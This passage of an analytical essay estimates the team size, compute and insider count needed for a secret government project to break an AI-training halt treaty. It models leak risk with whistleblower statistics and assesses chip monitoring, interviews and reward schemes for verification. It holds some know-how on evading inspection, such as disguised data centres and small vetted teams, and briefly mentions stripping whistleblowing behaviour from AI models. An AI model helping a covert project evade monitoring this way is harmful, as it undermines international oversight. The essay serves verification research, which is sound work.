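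The answer may also change quickly, because these tests mostly used models from the middle of 2026. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. These limits may also have lowered Fable 5's InnovationEval result. A secret project that depended on hosted agents could face the same limits.

### If an agreement stops the frontier

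Public recipes keep improving as the frontier moves. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) reports that in September 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 552 billion parameters, outscored the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 Pro on a widely used index at about a quarter of the cost per token. A team that started copying V4 Pro that summer would have been copying an outdated model by autumn.

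An agreement that stopped large training runs would end most of this progress. A slow copier would no longer fall further behind, so a team that took two years could produce the same model as one that took six months. But by following public recipes exactly, the team would get a model only about as good as one that anybody could already download. The small number of people needed for copying is therefore less worrying after a halt, unless copying is a first step towards a better model.

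A government that can recruit people from closed laboratories might get further by copying than one that relies only on published methods. Epoch lists moves between companies and gossip among researchers as two ways unpublished methods spread. A former employee may remember which methods worked and which failed, and that could save a project much of the cost of discovery.

Epoch's argument about compute is also less reassuring after a halt, because it applies to a race in which the richer companies keep improving their models. Once they have stopped, a secret project no longer has to improve faster than they do. With a tenth of their chips, the project would take much longer, but it could still overtake them if it stayed hidden long enough.

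Research on small models could continue under the draft treaty. It would leave 16 H100s unmonitored, which provide about 140,000 chip-hours a year, enough for roughly 70,000 experiments the size of Fable 5's. Each would be thousands of times too small to need approval. The draft would make it harder to check whether improvements to small models also work on large ones, and Magic found that many don't.

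A more efficient recipe could also weaken the limits. Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss with about a sixth of the compute at which the draft would ban a run, though a run of that size would still need approval and monitoring. At the speed assumed earlier for a well-run H100, 16 chips would take 40 years to train a model with DeepSeek's recipe, but less than ten months with Magic's, if they had enough memory. A fixed compute limit therefore becomes less strict as recipes improve, so negotiators would need a way to lower it.

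### A larger run of an old recipe

A government with enough chips might not need better ideas, since it could run an old recipe with more compute. Researchers describe the benefit with a scaling law, which in its simplest form is:

L = k × C^(−b)

In the formula L = kC^(−b), L is the prediction loss, C is the training compute, and k and b are numbers that researchers fit to earlier runs. On the research papers, Magic's loss fell from 0.527 to 0.383 as compute rose a thousandfold, which gives b ≈ 0.046. With that value, ten times the compute should reduce the loss by about 10%. The last tenfold increase reduced it by only 6%, so the formula may overestimate the improvement for large runs.

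Suppose a project runs DeepSeek V4 Pro's recipe with ten times the compute, and its loss falls by between 6% and 10%. The loss on research papers would drop from 0.404 to between 0.36 and 0.38. This is at least slightly better than Magic's largest model, and the project would have needed no new method to get there. A comparison of the final runs shows what it would have to provide instead:

| Route | Compute for the final run | Time on 2,048 H100s | Original research |
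|---|---|---|---|
| Copy DeepSeek V4 Pro's recipe | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 months | Very little |
| Run that recipe with ten times the compute | 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 years | Little, apart from finding more data |
| Train a model like Magic's largest | About 10²⁴ FLOP | 19 days | Almost two years' work by up to a few dozen people |

The times assume the speed that Ai2 reached with Olmo 3. Finishing the tenfold run in five months would require about 20,000 H100s. If these chips failed as often as the ones that trained Llama 3, the job would stop every two and a half hours. That would require excellent automatic recovery and many more technicians, but not necessarily more researchers.

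Data could be a harder limit. If a project scales model size and training tokens equally, ten times the compute requires √10, or about 3.2, times as many tokens. For a recipe like DeepSeek-V3's, that means about 47 trillion tokens, while the public pool Ai2 collected for Olmo 3 has 9 trillion. The project could instead put more of the compute into a larger model, repeat its text or generate more with another model, but each option would probably make its compute less effective or require more experiments. Magic's estimate of more than $100 million for DeepSeek's recipe also doesn't account for whether enough data exists.

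It is also uncertain how much better the model would be in practice, because a 6% lower loss could make a large difference on long tasks or very little. The closed models it is meant to surpass may already have been trained with as much compute or more. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is close to the compute in this example, and closed models have improved since.

The objection is still largely right about people. A government can replace many researchers with chips, and it may be able to pass a halted frontier with a core team not much larger than one that copies published recipes. But 20,000 chips are far easier to detect than 2,048, so inspectors watching for this route would rely less on whistleblowers and more on physical monitoring. Original research has the opposite effect, since it brings more people into the secret and reduces the hardware needed. It also creates a recipe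 that others can copy, so a single leak could reduce the number of chips that every later violator needs.

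## From the training team to everyone who knows

Besides the people who train the model, a forbidden project needs people to approve it, fund it, find it a building and keep it secret, and most of them will know what it is for. AI agents may have cut the core team of a copying project to about two people, but they do much less to reduce the number of people who could expose it.

### Who has to know

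A government project needs at least one official with the authority to break the agreement, and usually another who controls the money. It also needs security staff, who have to know what they are protecting. After the contractor Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance programmes in 2013, the National Security Agency (NSA) began to treat every employee as a possible risk. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the measures the NSA adopted: two authorised people must approve high-risk tasks, monitors watch staff for unusual behaviour, and independent auditors look for breaches. These measures make leaks harder, but they also require staff to run them.

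Most hardware staff and suppliers can do their work without knowing its purpose, except for people who diagnose the training job itself. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, includes finance, procurement and legal staff among the employees who might have information about a violation.

A ban would turn many unwitting helpers into potential witnesses. Today, a technician who installs 2,048 chips sees nothing illegal. Under the draft treaty, having more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility would itself be a violation, so the technician, the dealer who sold the chips or the electrician who connected the power could report the building without knowing anything about the model. Disguising the site would probably add more potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues expect a data centre built underground,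 or made to look like another kind of facility, to need more accomplices than an ordinary one.

The number of insiders is therefore a minimum for the number of people who could expose the project.

### How secrecy changes the number

A secret project would have to reveal its purpose to partners like Arcee's or do their work itself, including any on-call shifts. It also couldn't describe a failing run to outside experts in enough detail to get useful advice.

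Hiring is harder too. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma under a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Suppose that one in ten of the engineers a project approached agreed to join. To hire six, it would have to approach about sixty, and the 54 who refused would know that somebody was recruiting for illegal work. Inspectors could add to the risk by running sting operations, as Scher suggests, in which they pose as recruiters or chip buyers. A government that recruited from its own military laboratories would get fewer refusals but have fewer experienced people to choose from.

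The project needs less from others because it uses public data, open software and agents running on its own chips. It also has no customers or investors.

For a team copying a published recipe, these savings probably outweigh the losses, since data was the largest outside contribution to Arcee's model and is also the easiest to download. A team trying to pass the frontier is in a worse position because nobody has published what it most needs to know, so outside advice would be more useful to it but also harder to get.

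### Four projects compared

Nobody seems to have published a count of the other insiders in a secret AI project, so any estimate has to start from an assumption. A lean project might have five: two officials, a security officer, a data centre manager and a buyer. A more bureaucratic one might have thirty: ten officials, ten security staff and ten people in hardware and procurement. The table uses this range for the first three projects. It doubles the range for an attempt to pass the frontier, which would need many more chips or researchers.

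| Project | Core team | Where the core figures come from | Other insiders (assumed) | All insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training open weights | 3–22 | Low: the invented workload of 75 person-weeks, over six months. High: the credits for INTELLECT-3 | 5–30 | 8–52 |
| Pretraining from a published recipe, with human engineers | 5–20 | Low: the invented workload of 260 person-weeks, over a year. High: Arcee's thirteen daily staff and Prime Intellect's seven | 5–30 | 10–50 |
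| The same, with AI agents | 2–5 | Low: Mirendil's one researcher and an assumed second person. High: assumed, with two people for pretraining and three for post-training | 5–30 | 7–35 |
| Passing the frontier | 20–85 | Low: assumed, with a team like Arcee's running an old recipe on far more chips. High: the core contributors to GPT-4 | 10–60 | 30–145 |

The figure for GPT-4 comes from Baker and colleagues, who counted the names in OpenAI's technical report. They also counted 222 core contributors to Meta's Llama 3 and 712 to Google's Gemini. Companies define a core contributor differently, and none of these three was trying to keep its team small, so the lowest count, GPT-4's, is the most useful here. It leaves out the Microsoft staff who helped with the computing.

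Post-training has a slightly higher maximum than pretraining only because INTELLECT-3's developers also built a new training framework, so the post-training minimum is a better measure of how much work open weights save.

Agents cut the upper estimate of the core team for pretraining from 20 people to 5, but they cut the upper estimate of all insiders only from 50 to 35. In the first three projects, the total depends most on the assumed number of other insiders. Raising that number from 5 to 30 adds 25 people, while the low and high estimates of the core team differ by 19, 15 and 3 people. For passing the frontier, the size of the core team matters more, because the project could rely on extra chips or on original research, and that choice changes the total by up to 65 people.

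### How likely insiders are to talk

The risk calculations so far gave each insider a made-up 1% chance of exposing the project. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate such a figure from real cases, to test claims such as a faked Moon landing. For a group of constant size, the model is:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L is the chance that the secret comes out within t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is each person's chance of revealing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident.

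Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. That gave a yearly rate of about 4 in a million per person for the first two and 245 in a million for the FBI secret.

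These rates are deliberately low, because Grimes counted nearly everyone who might have known, including all 30,000 NSA staff for PRISM and 500 forensic staff for the FBI. Only 28 FBI agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. If only they knew, the same calculation gives 0.44% per person a year, which is 18 times higher. Over two years, that is almost 0.9%, close to the made-up 1%. But the sample biases the rates upward, because it includes only secrets that were exposed.

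The choice of rate affects the risk of exposure more than the headcount does. If the project with agents lasts two years, the risk at 0.44% a year is 6% with seven insiders and 25% with 35. With 35 insiders, the risk is less than 2% at Grimes's own rate for the FBI and about 0.03% at the PRISM rate. An agreement that made people more willing to report could therefore raise the risk of exposure by more than smaller teams would lower it.

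For groups that change in size, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaces the original formula with one that adds up the risk over the whole period. When the risk is small, it is roughly p times the number of insider-years, so ten people who know for two years are about as risky as twenty who know for one. A longer schedule means a project needs fewer engineers, but it hardly changes the total years of engineering, while officials and security staff have to keep quiet for longer. Chip limits that slow a project therefore give insiders more time to come forward.

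Agents can also lower the risk by shortening the project. If the whole project took three and a half months, as Mirendil's training did, the risk with 35 insiders at the higher rate would fall from 25% to 4%. It would fall much less if the government first had to build a data centre.

The evidence from studies of actual whistleblowers is mixed. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined a random sample from lists of well-known cases between 1978 and 2020. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have moral motives, and at least two thirds first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. One case in five involved intelligence work, so people whose profession depends on secrecy sometimes speak out. The anonymous account of Huawei's Pangu models, if genuine, is an example from AI.

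Other findings are less encouraging for a treaty. Half the whistleblowers first told someone inside their organisation, which in a secret state project would mean telling the people who run it. Continuous wrongdoing with a known end date lasted a median of three years. A team that needs only one year could finish its model before a report had any effect.

The median organisation in the sample had about 38,000 employees, so the cases are weak evidence about groups of ten. Between 57 and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and in a very small group the leader could more easily guess who had talked. The sample also contains only people whose reports succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate what share of insiders would report.

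Automation could leave insiders with less to report. *AIs as Whistleblowers* warns that employees may lose detailed knowledge of the work as AI takes it over, and proposes training AI systems to report misconduct themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest something similar, but add that a violator could remove this behaviour from its models, though the people who did so could then become whistleblowers. With open-weight agents, the removal might involve only one or two people, so this safeguard would probably do little against a small project.

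### What the draft treaty asks of people

Three articles of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues deal mainly with researchers and informants. Article VIII would restrict research that makes general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on training methods that avoid monitored facilities. A team that copies a published recipe arguably improves nothing, so the limits on compute and chips would constrain it more than the research ban would. The ban targets projects like the fourth in the table.

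Article IX would require each country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in related fields and punishes violations. The United States and China would interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A version of Article IX on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further, giving the interviews to the treaty's own agency and adding monitoring of researchers' whereabouts. Scher and colleagues cite a gentler precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

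Article X would protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including contractors and suppliers, as well as their family members. It would cancel confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports, require secure reporting channels and oblige countries to offer asylum. Covering suppliers matters because a chip dealer who knows nothing about a model can still reveal an undeclared data centre.

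The draft doesn't require payments to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues mention the idea but worry that it may look like paying citizens to betray their countries. In the later paper, Scher points to an American programme that pays informants on financial crime 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty would need a separate fund to copy this, because a government that breaks an agreement may never pay a fine.

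A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection, which requires the host country to open the site within 24 hours. Each country could face up to twenty a year. But the draft requires consensus on the treaty's Executive Council. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own site. The website's version of *Article X* requires only a majority. The voting rule could affect how many people come forward, since doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent in at least 40% of Beri and Baker's cases.

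### Whether verification plans estimate the team

Verification proposals from 2025 usually combine evidence from people with controls on chips. Baker and colleagues describe six layers, three of which use equipment: security features in the chips, devices that sample the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think the personnel methods could start soonest, because a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers solve several hard problems.

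*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds financial intelligence and the tracking of experts. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 2,048 would cost about $64 million, far more than a year's pay for any of the copying teams in the table. Financial intelligence would therefore mainly reveal spending on hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that countries could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions.

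Scher and colleagues estimate how many experts exist, but none of these proposals seems to estimate the smallest team that could break an agreement. They added up the contributors to six models, which came to 2,708, then allowed for companies missing from that total and estimated that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers. They think only hundreds are critical to frontier work. They also cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who put the number of people he would trust with a giant computing budget at "sub-150". These estimates describe the pool from which a project might recruit, and a single team could be much smaller.

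Baker and colleagues come closer to giving a team size when they write that large-scale AI development typically involves hundreds of people. They base this on contributor lists, which are a poor guide to the minimum. Counts of the same list also differ, with Baker and colleagues finding 529 contributors to Llama 3 and Scher and colleagues finding 559. Baker and colleagues recognise that a violator might use a small, carefully vetted group, and that automation could shrink it further. Scher and colleagues also accept that some forbidden research might need only a few people. Neither group works out how much such small teams would weaken whistleblowing.

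### Watching chips or watching experts

There is a good case for basing verification on chips, because so few people need to know about a small project. Scher argues that once AI can do most AI research, "only compute is needed", and 2,048 chips are harder to hide than two engineers.

But inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the best ways of finding covert projects. Monitoring chips therefore still depends on people, mostly those who sell, install and power the hardware. Agents have not made these people unnecessary. An agreement meant to address small teams should direct its reporting channels and rewards at these workers as much as at AI researchers.

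Chip monitoring is also weaker against research than against large training runs. Scher cites a study of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developing around half of the innovations took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. The draft would leave twice that many chips unmonitored.

The opposite conclusion is that a few scarce experts are easier to account for than many ordinary engineers. Interviewing 5,000 researchers twice a year would take 25 interviewers, if each did two interviews a day for 200 days. Suppose an interviewer has a 10% chance of noticing that an insider is lying. Five insiders would have twenty interviews between them in two years, with an 88% chance that at least one interview raised suspicion. If honest people raised false suspicion in 1% of interviews, investigators would have a manageable 200 or so false alarms to check over the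 same period.

These percentages are invented, and the calculation is too generous, because someone who lies well once will probably do so again. It also assumes that all five insiders are on the list. That is plausible for a project trying to pass the frontier, which would want people with rare experience, but less so for a copying project. Arcee's engineers had never pretrained anything like Trinity Large, so a list of established experts might not have included them.

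A list broad enough to include such people would be much longer. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, according to Scher and colleagues, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Interviewing just the 70,000 would take 350 interviewers and produce about 2,800 false alarms in two years. Tracking experts is therefore a poor way to find a team that follows a published recipe, though it is a reasonable way to look for original research. Tracking them will also get harder as manuals and agents improve, because more people will be able to do the work and each project will need fewer of them.
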